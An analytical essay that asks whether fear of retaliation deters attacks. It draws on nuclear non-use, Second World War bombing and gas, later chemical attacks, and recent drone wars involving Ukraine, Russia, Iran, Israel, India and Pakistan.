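Fear is the usual explanation, and a good one for the two superpowers. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States was demanding that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, an American spy plane strayed over the far east of Siberia. *Too Close for Comfort*, a study by Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) for the London institute Chatham House, quotes the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's letter of complaint to President Kennedy. Khrushchev wrote that his forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear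 bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step". He was plainly thinking about what American weapons could do to him.

Fear of retaliation explains much less where the target had no nuclear weapons. For about ten years after 1945 the United States had a nuclear monopoly, then an overwhelming lead. Some senior officials seriously discussed using the bomb in the Korean War, but the United States never did. It also refrained in Vietnam, where it dropped conventional bombs with the explosive power of dozens of Hiroshima bombs, and in 1991 against Iraqi troops in open desert, where a small nuclear weapon would have killed few civilians. Britain refrained in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons. Lewis and colleagues report that in the first days of Israel's 1973 war with Egypt and Syria, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked to prepare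 a nuclear demonstration and the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused, according to an aide to one of her advisers.

Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a taboo, a shared belief that nobody may use nuclear weapons first. Leaders in the 1950s did not expect a taboo to form. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, accepted "the ultimate inevitability" that small nuclear weapons would come to count as conventional. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, traces the change to protest movements, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons, which pushed for a ban while the American government resisted. The stalemate between the superpowers contributed only in the 1960s, after the taboo had begun to form. The taboo covers every nuclear weapon, however small, so leaders would know they were breaking it.

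Believers in deterrence reply that some of the weak countries had nuclear-armed backers, as North Vietnam did. A government might also spare a weak enemy for fear of setting a precedent that others would later follow against it, which is a fear of delayed retaliation. The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* summarises a third explanation, the political scientist T. V. Paul's view that nuclear states deter themselves because using such a terrible weapon would ruin their reputation. Tannenwald does not claim that the taboo explains most of the non-use, and she leaves room for luck. John Mueller, another political scientist, has argued that rich countries were already losing interest in major war, which would make nuclear weapons largely irrelevant. Historians can't settle the matter because they have only one Cold War to study and no version of it without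 nuclear weapons for comparison.

Tannenwald also makes an observation more relevant to drones, that nuclear weapons have repeatedly failed to stop countries without them from attacking countries that had them. China fought American troops in Korea, North Vietnam fought them in Vietnam, Argentina seized the Falklands from Britain in 1982, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel in 1991. These governments presumably judged, correctly, that nobody would respond with a nuclear strike. A non-nuclear state that attacks a nuclear power with drones is in much the same position as Argentina was and can make the same judgment.

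The shortage of bomb materials, which Choussat stresses, helps explain why few states and no independent groups have nuclear weapons, although some countries that could have built them, such as Sweden and Switzerland, chose not to. But the shortage cannot explain why the governments that built thousands of weapons left them unused.

### How close the record came to ending

Lewis and colleagues list 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when somebody came close to using nuclear weapons, mostly through error or misunderstanding. Four happened in the weeks around the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American ships and aircraft were harassing the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo and had surfaced to charge its batteries. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board. In his account, which the National Security Archive at George Washington University released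 in 2022, planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the submarine with searchlights on and fired more than 300 shells.

Other officers cited by the National Security Archive (2022) said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had broken out, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the way down, and Arkhipov, who could see that the Americans were only signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. The evidence is indirect, because Arkhipov avoided the subject of the torpedo in his own account and none of the officers who described the order had witnessed the exchange. If their account is right, it shows a gap in deterrence, because the threat of war cannot restrain a captain who believes that war has already started.

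Fear caused some of the danger. Soviet leaders in the early 1980s were so worried about a surprise attack that they had their intelligence services look for signs of one. On the night of 25 September 1983, their satellite system reported five American missiles on the way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, and reported the warning as a false alarm. Six weeks later, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. A 1990 American review concluded that Washington might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

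Some false alarms were less likely to start a nuclear war than they sound. American computers falsely reported Soviet attacks in 1979 and 1980, once because someone had fed test data into the live system and once because of a faulty chip. Bomber crews started their engines. But in a memo that Time magazine later described, Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that there was "no chance" of anyone taking an irretrievable step based on ambiguous computer data. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that Petrov's superiors might have reached the same conclusion he did. Still, on several occasions the outcome depended on an officer who doubted what he had been told, and an autonomous weapon has no such officer unless its designers include one.

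### What 81 clean years can prove

Suppose the chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war has been the same, p, in every year since August 1945. The chance of 81 years without nuclear use is then (1 − p)^81. By convention, statisticians reject a value of p if it would have made the actual record less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − p)^81 equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81), or about 3.6 per cent. The record therefore does not rule out an annual risk of 3.6 per cent, which would be alarming.

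| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 clean years | Chance of at least one use in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 84% |

The record refutes the worst forecasts. Snow was certain of an explosion within ten years, which implies a yearly risk of about 20 per cent. At that rate, the chance of 81 years without one is about one in 70 million. But the record is only about twice as likely under a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as under one of 1 per cent, so it is weak evidence that the world has been fairly safe rather than dangerous.

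The calculation wrongly assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year's outcome is independent of the last. October 1962 was far more dangerous than most months before or since, and National Defense University's *Strategic Assessment 2025* put the risk of nuclear war between great powers at its highest since the Cold War. Attitudes may be shifting too. At the Hiroshima anniversary in August 2026, the city's mayor deplored leaders who still treat nuclear deterrence as realistic, amid speculation that Japan's government might drop its rule against letting nuclear weapons into the country (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Hiroshima marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary*, Associated Press). If the risk is rising, a limit based on the past is a poor guide to the future.

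If the danger is concentrated in crises, it makes more sense to count crises. With the 13 near misses that Lewis and colleagues list, the same method gives 1 − 0.05^(1/13), so each could have had a chance of up to 21 per cent of ending in nuclear use. This treats very different incidents as alike and assumes the list is complete, which it surely is not. The count also begins just after the only two nuclear attacks, which makes the record look better. And if a nuclear war would probably have left nobody to do this calculation, anyone doing it was bound to find a record without one.

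The calculation also does not explain the record of non-use. Armed drones have no such record, because states have used them in war for more than two decades.

### Bombers and gas from 1932 to 1945

In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister then serving in the cabinet, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He thought the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours. This was deterrence by punishment, long before Brodie and the atomic bomb. British planners later prepared for some 600,000 deaths in the first two months of a war with Germany.

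In September 1939 Germany bombed Warsaw, and Poland could not bomb Berlin in return. Britain and Germany could bomb each other's cities but mostly avoided doing so for about eight months. This pattern fits the explanation that fear of retaliation prevents attacks. On 14 May 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, killing nearly 900 people, and the next day the British cabinet approved raids on industry in the Ruhr. On 24 August some German crews bombed central London, apparently by mistake, and British aircraft attacked Berlin the following night. On 7 September Germany began the Blitz, which killed more than 40,000 people in Britain over eight months.

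The British and German governments both described their raids as retaliation, but retaliation stopped neither side. Once each government expected to be bombed whatever it did, it had nothing to gain from restraint. The early raids also killed far fewer people than forecast, which made the threat less frightening. Allied bombing eventually killed between 350,000 and 600,000 people in Germany. In March 1945, when Japan could do almost nothing to American cities, an American raid on Tokyo killed about 100,000 people in a single night.

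Baldwin was partly wrong about defence. Enough bombers got through to wreck cities, but defenders didn't need to stop them all. A crew that faces a 5 per cent chance of being shot down on each raid has only a 21 per cent chance of surviving thirty raids. Heavy losses pushed the Germans into bombing mainly at night. Increasing the attackers' losses in this way is a form of deterrence by denial, though it works less well against one-way drones, which have no crew to lose.

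Poison gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war. Both sides in the Second World War still stockpiled it, and Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked. In May 1942 Winston Churchill publicly promised to spread gas over military targets across Germany if the Germans used it against the Soviet Union. Apart from a few disputed incidents, nobody used gas on the battlefields of Europe.

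There is good evidence that fear of retaliation helped keep Germany and the Allies from using gas against each other in the Second World War. In 1943 one of Hitler's chemical experts told him, wrongly, that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. In July 1944 Churchill wanted to consider using gas, and his military advisers argued against it, partly because Germany would reply. The Americans shipped mustard gas to Italy so that they could retaliate if Germany used gas. German aircraft sank the ship at Bari in December 1943, and the gas killed more than 80 servicemen. But gas also had practical drawbacks. It slowed the side that used it, the German army relied on horses, which were hard to protect, and most soldiers had masks.

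States used gas against people who could not retaliate with it. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China from 1937. Germany held back from using gas on the battlefield but murdered well over two million people with it in its camps, most of them Jews. The claim that gas was not used in the Second World War is true only of fighting between armies that both had it.

The governments that burned each other's cities refrained from gassing each other in the same years, though both kinds of attack risked retaliation. A likely reason is that gas, like nuclear weapons in Tannenwald's account, has a clear line between use and non-use that everyone can recognise. The line between bombing a factory and bombing the streets around it is blurred, and a lost crew could cross it by accident. An attack by drones with ordinary explosives could likewise spread from a barracks to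 a power station to a crowd without crossing a limit that everyone had recognised in advance.

### Gas in Iraq and Syria

Iraq used mustard gas and then nerve agents against Iran from 1983 until their war ended in 1988, killing thousands and injuring tens of thousands. Iran had no comparable arsenal. The UN Security Council condemned the use of gas but imposed no penalty on Iraq. On 16 March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian and Kurdish forces had just taken, and killed up to 5,000 people, mostly civilians.

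Three years later Iraq faced an American-led coalition that included nuclear powers, and did not use gas. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush had warned Saddam Hussein in a letter of terrible consequences if he did. Many people credit nuclear deterrence, but Bush made the same threat about Kuwait's oil installations in that letter, and the retreating Iraqis set fire to more than 600 oil wells. The threat may have worked for gas and not for oil because Saddam doubted that anyone would retaliate on a vast scale over burning oil. Or Iraq may have held back its gas for practical reasons, since the ground war lasted only a hundred hours and coalition troops had protective suits.

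In Syria, an outside power made the threat on behalf of victims who could not retaliate. In August 2012, President Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in the civil war would cross a "red line" and change his view of direct intervention. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to more than 1,400, the US government's figure. Obama prepared to strike and asked Congress to approve it, then accepted a Russian proposal under which Syria would give up its chemical weapons.

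People often say American threats lost their credibility when the United States did not strike Syria after the 2013 sarin attack at Ghouta, but Syria did hand over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It also kept or rebuilt enough for more attacks. Sarin killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at an air base. After an attack at Douma killed about 40 people a year later, the United States, Britain and France struck Syria again. The American government accused Syria of using chlorine once more in 2019. The threat of force seems to have prevented more chemical attacks on the scale of Ghouta but not smaller ones, as might be expected when the punishment was one night of missile strikes and the gain was a rebel-held town.

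American support for military action over chemical weapons proved less firm than it had looked. In the 2012 poll that Kallenborn cites, most Americans favoured military involvement if Syria used chemical weapons on its people, and 70 per cent favoured it if Syria lost control of them. After Syria used them at Ghouta in 2013, polls found that most Americans opposed missile strikes. This weakens Kallenborn's hope that the label "weapon of mass destruction" would make drone massacres much easier to punish.

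### Groups with little to lose

Unlike most violent groups, the sect Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, a great deal of money and trained scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted an apocalyptic war, which made ordinary deterrence useless. The sect's attempts to use biological agents in the early 1990s killed nobody. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. The police suspected a local man who had reported the attack, and the sect remained free. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

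Asahara expected a police raid and hoped that the subway attack would disrupt it, so the prospect of punishment brought the killing forward. The toll stayed low because the sarin was of poor quality and hard to use. Japan hanged Asahara and 12 followers in 2018, but his case offers almost no support for the idea that fear prevented mass death. It supports Choussat's explanation that earlier weapons were hard to use well.

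In September 2001, 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States without exotic weapons. Neither the country's thousands of nuclear weapons nor the prospect of retaliation deterred the hijackers, who intended to die. The retaliation was enormous, and within months it had driven the Taliban, who had sheltered the hijackers' organisation, from power in Afghanistan.

The 1994 genocide in Rwanda is a strong counterexample to the claim that people with cheap means of killing have mostly refrained from using them. In about a hundred days, soldiers, militias and civilians acting for the government killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, many with machetes. The government knew that the other side could hit back, because it was already fighting a Tutsi-led rebel army, but this did not prevent the killing. The rebels drove the government from the country in July.

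### Who held back, and from whom

| Weapon and case | Could the victim reply in kind? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: Japan, 1945 | No | Two attacks, up to 250,000 dead |
| Nuclear: the superpowers, after 1949 | Yes | No use, several near misses |
| Nuclear: Korea, Vietnam, the Falklands, Afghanistan | No, though some had nuclear-armed allies | No use |
| Bombing of cities: Warsaw in 1939, Japan in 1945 | No | Heavy bombing |
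| Bombing of cities: Britain and Germany | Yes | About eight months of restraint, then years of bombing |
| Gas: European battlefields, 1939–45 | Yes | Almost no use |
| Gas: Ethiopia, China, the German camps | No | Widespread use |
| Gas: Iran and the Kurds, 1983–88 | Hardly | Repeated use |
| Gas: the coalition against Iraq, 1991 | Yes, and with nuclear weapons | No use |
| Gas: Syria, 2013–19 | No, but outside powers made threats | Repeated use, on a smaller scale after 2013 |
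| Gas: Aum Shinrikyo, 1994–95 | Only by arresting its members | Two deadly attacks, limited by poor weapons |

Gas best fits the explanation that fear of retaliation deters attacks, since in nearly every case armies used it on people who could not retaliate and did not use it on those who could. Nuclear weapons fit less well, because after 1945 governments did not use them even against weak enemies. The taboo, or something like it, must be part of the explanation for this. The bombing of cities shows that the ability to retaliate may not deter attacks even between evenly matched states if the limit is vague and one mistake can start the exchange.

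There is no taboo against armed drones, and no agreed line between tolerable and intolerable drone attacks. A country that can retaliate in kind may still get some of the protection that gas masks and gas stockpiles gave European armies in the Second World War. Countries and peoples without that ability may be as vulnerable as the Ethiopians Italy gassed in 1935–36 and the Kurds Iraq gassed at Halabja in 1988.

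## Case records: drone attacks between states

Ukraine and Iran, which have no nuclear weapons, have recently sent drones against states that do, and India and Pakistan, which both have them, have sent drones against each other. If fear of retaliation deters drone attacks anywhere, it should deter attacks on countries with nuclear weapons, since no other country can threaten anything worse. The questions for each conflict are what threat was in place beforehand, what the attackers hit and how much harm they did, how the victim answered, and whether the attacks then grew or shrank. People chose nearly all the targets, so these wars test deterrence against cheap drones rather than autonomous weapons. Most of the big raids also combined drones with missiles, and the missiles often did more of the killing.

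### Ukraine's drones and Russia's nuclear doctrine

On 19 November 2024 President Vladimir Putin approved a new policy on when Russia might use nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, the 2020 policy allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack if the attack threatened "the very existence of the state". The new policy requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus.

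The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists two conditions bearing directly on drones under which Russia may consider nuclear use. The first is reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or uncrewed vehicles that cross its border. The equivalent condition in 2020 covered only ballistic missiles. Putin announced the wider wording in September 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*. The second condition is enemy action that affects military sites whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response.

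The policy does not commit Russia to using nuclear weapons. It gives no figure for "massive", the president alone decides, and Russia openly lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among its principles of deterrence. This vagueness prevents an enemy from attacking just below a known threshold. But an enemy can also guess that the real threshold is much higher than the wording suggests, and test that guess by gradually sending more drones.

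Ukraine did roughly that. In March 2025 Russia's defence ministry said it had shot down 337 Ukrainian drones in one night, 91 of them around Moscow, which must come close to any ordinary meaning of "massive". In 2026 Ukraine turned its long-range drones on Russia's oil industry, and between January and November it hit all 20 of the country's largest refineries, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Struck Russia's 20 Largest Oil Refineries in 2026* (2026). In November alone it hit 17 refineries, and the attacks affected about 60 per cent of Russia's refining capacity (Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026)). Militarnyi is a Ukrainian outlet, and an affected refinery may still be working. But *From Rostov to Perm, Ukraine's drones attacked 15 Russian refineries in November* (Zoria, 2026) also gives a low figure for Russia's actual refining in the middle of that month, about half of capacity.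 The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, said the campaign was still intensifying in mid-November, according to NV's *Ukraine intensifies long-range strikes on Russia, targeting three key sectors* (2026).

Russia has responded with more and bigger conventional raids on Ukraine, but has not used a nuclear weapon. Ukraine's leaders must have expected this. If, again with invented numbers, a nuclear strike would do Ukraine 1,000 units of harm and the refinery campaign brings it 20 units of benefit, the campaign makes sense only if the chance of provoking a strike is below 2 per cent. A country fighting for its survival may value the campaign far more than that and accept a bigger risk, so Kyiv's exact estimate of that chance can't be inferred from its behaviour. But every large Ukrainian raid that drew no nuclear response gave Kyiv a reason to lower its estimate.

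Russia may have aimed its new nuclear doctrine at NATO rather than Ukraine. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) interpreted it as an attempt to intimidate NATO governments out of supporting Ukraine, and did not think it raised the danger of nuclear use in the war (PISM's *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*). The doctrine treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both. Nuclear threats seem to have worked better on NATO than on Ukraine. Washington refused for most of the war to let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles deep into Russia, partly for fear of escalation, and relented only days before Putin signed the doctrine. No NATO country has gone to war with Russia. Russia's nuclear arsenal probably helped to keep much stronger armies out of the war, though it failed to stop Ukrainian drones.

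### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used more than 100 small drones to attack four Russian airfields, including one in the Arctic and one in Siberia. Each drone cost less than $1,000, according to *Caught in the "Spiderweb"* (2025), an analysis by the independent Russian outlet The Insider. Three of the airfields housed long-range bombers that can carry nuclear warheads and are part of the force with which Russia threatens to retaliate. About six months earlier, Putin had approved a nuclear doctrine that covers such attacks.

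The SBU put the damage at 41 aircraft and about $7 billion, but other counts were lower. American officials told Reuters that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10, and a senior NATO official put the number destroyed at 10 to 13 (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025). Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, counted 12 destroyed bombers in the available images (RUSI, *How Ukraine pulled off an audacious attack deep inside Russia*, 2025). The Insider's best estimate is that Russia lost the use of 12 to 14 bombers, at least temporarily, which is up to 15 per cent of the whole fleet and about 20 per cent of its combat-ready bombers.

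Moscow could easily decide that the attack did not meet the doctrine's condition about disrupting a nuclear response, because Russia keeps most of its nuclear warheads on land-based missiles and submarines, which Ukraine had not touched. Even so, it is hard to think of a conventional attack on a nuclear power that came closer to meeting it. Keith Kellogg, President Trump's envoy, warned that the attack could lead to escalation, and Putin told Trump "very strongly" that he would have to respond, according to the Kyiv Independent (2025).

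Within days of Ukraine's attack on 1 June 2025, Russia launched more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles at Ukraine in a single night and called the raid a response to Ukrainian terrorism. The raid may have been only partly a response, because The Insider found that Russia was already increasing its attacks, from about 90 drones and missiles a day in January 2025 to 140 a day in August. The heaviest raids of the war up to then all came after 1 June, but a steady build-up would have produced that pattern too.

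Spider's Web led Russia to move many of its bombers to the Far East, which lengthened a typical combat mission from 4 or 5 hours of flying to about 23. Yet the bombers flew more missions than before, and neither side's punishment made the other attack less.

Ukraine is also the clearest case of a nuclear-armed state using drones against a country without nuclear protection. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in the 1990s, and no ally has promised to use nuclear weapons on its behalf. Russia has sent tens of thousands of long-range drones at Ukrainian cities and power stations, and uses short-range drones to hunt people near the front. By the end of 2025, the UN had verified almost 15,000 civilian deaths from all weapons since the invasion of February 2022, and it believes the true number is considerably higher.

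### Iran and Israel in 2024

Most experts believe that Israel has nuclear weapons, although its government neither confirms nor denies it. On 1 April 2024 an air strike on an Iranian consular building in Damascus killed seven officers of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Iran blamed Israel and promised revenge. Israel's foreign minister replied that Israel would strike inside Iran if Iran attacked from its own territory. President Biden said "Don't" when asked for his message to Iran.

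On the night of 13 April 2024, Iran launched about 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, its first attack on the country from Iranian soil. The Israeli army said that it and its partners had stopped 99 per cent of them and that none of the drones had reached Israeli territory. A few ballistic missiles slightly damaged an air base, and falling fragments badly injured a seven-year-old girl.

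Iran behaved as though it wanted to hit back without starting a war. Its foreign minister said it had given neighbouring countries 72 hours' notice, which American officials denied. While the drones were still in the air, Iran's mission to the UN wrote that the matter "can be deemed concluded". Israel answered six days later with one small strike near the city of Isfahan, which Iran played down. Both governments kept their promises, and each chose a size of attack that the other could safely ignore.

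The quiet lasted less than six months. On 1 October 2024, after Israel had killed the leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah, Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles and few or no drones at Israel. The attack killed one man, a Palestinian in the West Bank. Israel's reply on 26 October was much heavier than its April strike and destroyed air defences and missile factories. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran responded over twelve days with about 1,000 drones and more than 500 ballistic missiles. About 30 people died in Israel, nearly all from missiles.

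Deterrence may have limited Iran's attack in April 2024, but it didn't prevent it, and each later round was larger. Fear of Israel and the United States presumably explains why Iran gave notice, chose mostly military targets and publicly declared the matter closed. The outcome also depended on interception. If the 99 per cent of drones and missiles that failed had got through, they would have killed many more people, and Israel might have hit more than one radar in response. Nobody outside Tehran knows how many Iran expected to get through.

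### The 2026 war: Prince Sultan Air Base and the Strait of Hormuz

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The next day, as Iran vowed to strike back, Trump threatened to hit it "with a force that has never been seen before" (Stoimenova 2026, *We will hit them with a force that has never been seen*). Also that day, an Iranian attack on Prince Sultan Air Base, a Saudi base that American forces also use, fatally wounded an American sergeant.

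Iran then attacked Israel and most of the Arab states of the Gulf, whose territory or bases it accused the Americans of using. By 27 March the United Arab Emirates had counted 1,835 drones, 378 ballistic missiles and 15 cruise missiles, or about 65 drones a day. Some hit airports, oil facilities and homes. *Iranian attack on Saudi base injures at least 15 U.S. troops* (Madhani, Magdy and Finley, 2026) reported that Iran fired six ballistic missiles and 29 drones at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia that day, injuring at least 15 American troops, five of them seriously. An attack earlier in the week had injured 14.

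It isn't clear how much of the harm at the base came from drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Forces at Saudi Air Base Suffer Iranian Attack* attributes the injuries of 27 March to a missile and lists several refuelling aircraft and an E-3 radar plane among the damaged aircraft. The Jerusalem Post reported that Iran had probably destroyed the E-3. According to TASS (2026), the Revolutionary Guard claimed on 31 March to have killed or wounded at least 200 Americans at the base. That figure seems high, since the American total for the whole war at that point was 13 dead and just over 300 wounded.

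By mid-April, according to Fox 4's *Iran latest*, at least 3,000 people had died in Iran and over 2,100 in Lebanon, compared with 23 in Israel and over a dozen in the Arab states of the Gulf. The side that had made the threats caused most of these deaths, largely with crewed aircraft and missiles. Thousands of Iranian weapons killed comparatively few people, in large part because of interceptors that the Gulf states were using up fast.

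Trump's threat had little force because the United States and Israel were already bombing Iran and had killed its leader. Like the British and German governments in 1940, Iran's government had little reason to think that restraint would spare it.

Pakistan brokered a truce that took effect on 7 April, after nearly six weeks of fighting, and Trump extended it two weeks later (Council on Foreign Relations, *Trump's Iran Ceasefire Has Been Extended. So Has the Hormuz Standoff*, 2026). The truce sharply reduced the attacks but did not end them. In *Stalemate*, Strachota and Kohut describe occasional Iranian strikes on the Gulf states afterwards, mainly on the Emirates, while American ships blockaded Iran's ports and Iran restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas in peacetime.

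In mid-June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that exchanged sanctions relief for safe passage, in effect a "Hormuz deal", according to CFR. Iran still launched drones towards the strait every night, and American forces shot them down (Ynet, *US intercepts Iranian UAVs targeting Hormuz shipping every night since the deal*, 2026). After another exchange of strikes in late June both sides agreed to stop, an American official told AFP (Al-Monitor, 2026). By 15 July the United States had reimposed its blockade over attacks on ships, and Iran was again striking countries that host American forces (Arab News, *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran's attacks on ships*, 2026). A week later American forces bombed Iran for an eleventh night, and the Pentagon put the cost of the war at $37.5 billion (Hilotin, Vasundharadevi and colleagues, *US strikes Iran for 11th night as Hegseth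 reveals $37.5b cost*, 2026).

The attacks continued into the winter. *Hormuz turns into war zone* (Stephen N R, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that Iranian missiles and drones hit at least 15 merchant ships leaving the strait under American protection in the second half of November. American forces were intercepting about a dozen drones a day there. Officials told the newspaper that repeated air strikes on Iranian bases had not made the attacks less frequent. The Pentagon called most of the report inaccurate, and the White House says its blockade is severely damaging Iran's economy.

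The monitoring site Vigil Consilium's *Iran–Gulf weekly brief* (2026), which draws on warnings from a British naval office that tracks attacks on shipping, records further strikes on tankers on 2, 4 and 5 December. The warning for 2 December mentions only an "unknown projectile", so that strike may not have been by a drone. A dozen drones a day over the strait is far fewer than the Emirates alone faced in March. But Iran has kept up this lower level of attacks for months against the most powerful military in the world, and the sharp falls came after agreements rather than after threats or bombing. Fear of more bombing may have been one reason Iran agreed.

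### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan each have well over 100 nuclear warheads. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Before India responded, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told Reuters that his country would use nuclear weapons only if there was a direct threat to its existence. He probably meant this as a warning, but it also gave India a rough idea of how much it could do without provoking a nuclear response.

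India bombed nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir on 7 May and lost some aircraft in the fighting. Much of the later fighting involved drones. India attacked air-defence radars, including one at Lahore, with Israeli-made drones that crash into their targets. Pakistan claimed to have shot down 77 Indian drones by 9 May. India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones at 36 places along the border on the night of 8 May, which Pakistan denied. Two nuclear-armed states had never fought each other with drones on this scale.

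The drones killed few people. Pakistan reported 40 civilian deaths over the four days of fighting in May 2025 and India at least 21, and most died in Indian air and missile strikes or Pakistani shelling. But the drones helped the fighting grow. Neither air force had to send a pilot across the border, losing a drone left no dead crew to avenge, and both armies described each raid as a response to the previous one. On 10 May India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, including one in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan struck back at Indian bases. Its military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the arsenal, but Defence Minister Khawaja Asif then denied that any meeting had taken place.

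By that evening a ceasefire was in force. American officials had been calling both governments, and Trump took credit for the ceasefire, though India insists that the two armies agreed to it directly. Two days later India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail", and his government indicated that it would treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war. That November a car bomb in Delhi killed more than a dozen people. India did not attack Pakistan, and no comparable drone fighting followed that year.

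Of the conflicts described here, this one looks most like the Cold War. Both sides knew that each could destroy the other's cities. They fought for four days without going that far, and stopped soon after a mention of the nuclear command. The episode is a very good example of the stability-instability paradox, since the drone raids were the kind of smaller provocation that Jervis had in mind. It does not settle whether the nuclear danger ended the fighting or whether both governments stopped because they already had a victory to announce at home.

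### Two readings of the record

| Attacks | Threat beforehand | Harm to the victim | Victim's answer | Attacks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine on Russia, 2024–26 | A doctrine that allows a nuclear reply to massed drones | About a dozen bombers lost; refining cut to about half of capacity | Conventional raids on Ukraine | Rose |
| Iran on Israel, 2024 | Israel's presumed nuclear weapons and a promise to strike Iran | One child badly hurt in April, one man killed in October | One small strike in April, a heavy one in October | Paused for months, then rose |
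| Iran on US forces and the Gulf, 2026 | A promise of unprecedented force | 13 American dead and more than a dozen in the Gulf by mid-April | Air strikes and a blockade | Fell with the April truce, then resumed |
| India and Pakistan on each other, 2025 | Nuclear weapons on both sides | About 60 civilian deaths from all weapons | Further drones and missiles | Rose for four days, then stopped |

Nuclear weapons have not prevented drone attacks on the countries that own them. Russia, Israel, the United States, India and Pakistan have all suffered such attacks, and none responded with a nuclear weapon. Ukraine even attacked Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. Two more countries now belong on Tannenwald's list of non-nuclear countries that attacked nuclear powers, which runs from China in Korea to Iraq in 1991.

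Defenders of deterrence can reply that they promised fear would prevent mass killing, not every raid on a refinery. Mass killing has not happened on anything like a nuclear scale. The civilian deaths the UN had verified in almost four years of war in Ukraine total about a tenth of the deaths from the Hiroshima bomb. Ukraine and Iran had thousands of drones but never used them simply to kill as many people as possible in Moscow or Tel Aviv.

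I think the low death tolls are weaker evidence for nuclear deterrence than they first seem, because most wars since 1945 have also stayed far below the scale of Hiroshima, including many with no nuclear power involved or nearby. Air defences shot down most of the drones, and small drones carry too little explosive to kill a crowd unless many arrive together. Ukraine was also trying to cut Russia's income, and its fear was of losing the support of Western governments, which would be appalled by a massacre, rather than of nuclear retaliation.

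The Russian case also fits neither reading well. Nuclear weapons have protected Russia from invasion by NATO, as believers in deterrence would expect, but they have also protected it while it carried out the largest drone campaign in history, against a neighbour that has none.

### Why successful deterrence leaves nothing to count

Suppose governments seriously consider 100 drone raids on nuclear-armed rivals, and fear of retaliation stops 90 of them. A historian who collects drone raids will find the other ten, and the threat failed in all of them. If fear had stopped only 50, the historian would find 50 raids, and the threat would again have failed in every one. Because such a list contains only failures, the historian cannot use it to work out how often threats succeed. To do that, the historian would also need the raids that governments considered and gave up, which newspapers do not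 report.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit deterrence with every year that passes without a drone massacre. Such a year looks the same whether fear stopped ten governments from ordering a massacre or no government ever wanted one.

Cases that make the news are a biased sample in another way. The political scientist James Fearon has pointed out that a government that takes a rival's power seriously will usually not start a confrontation. Most governments that receive an explicit threat during a crisis had already taken that possibility into account, and they are the hardest to frighten. Iran's defiance in March 2026 is an extreme example and a poor guide to how other governments weigh American power in ordinary times.

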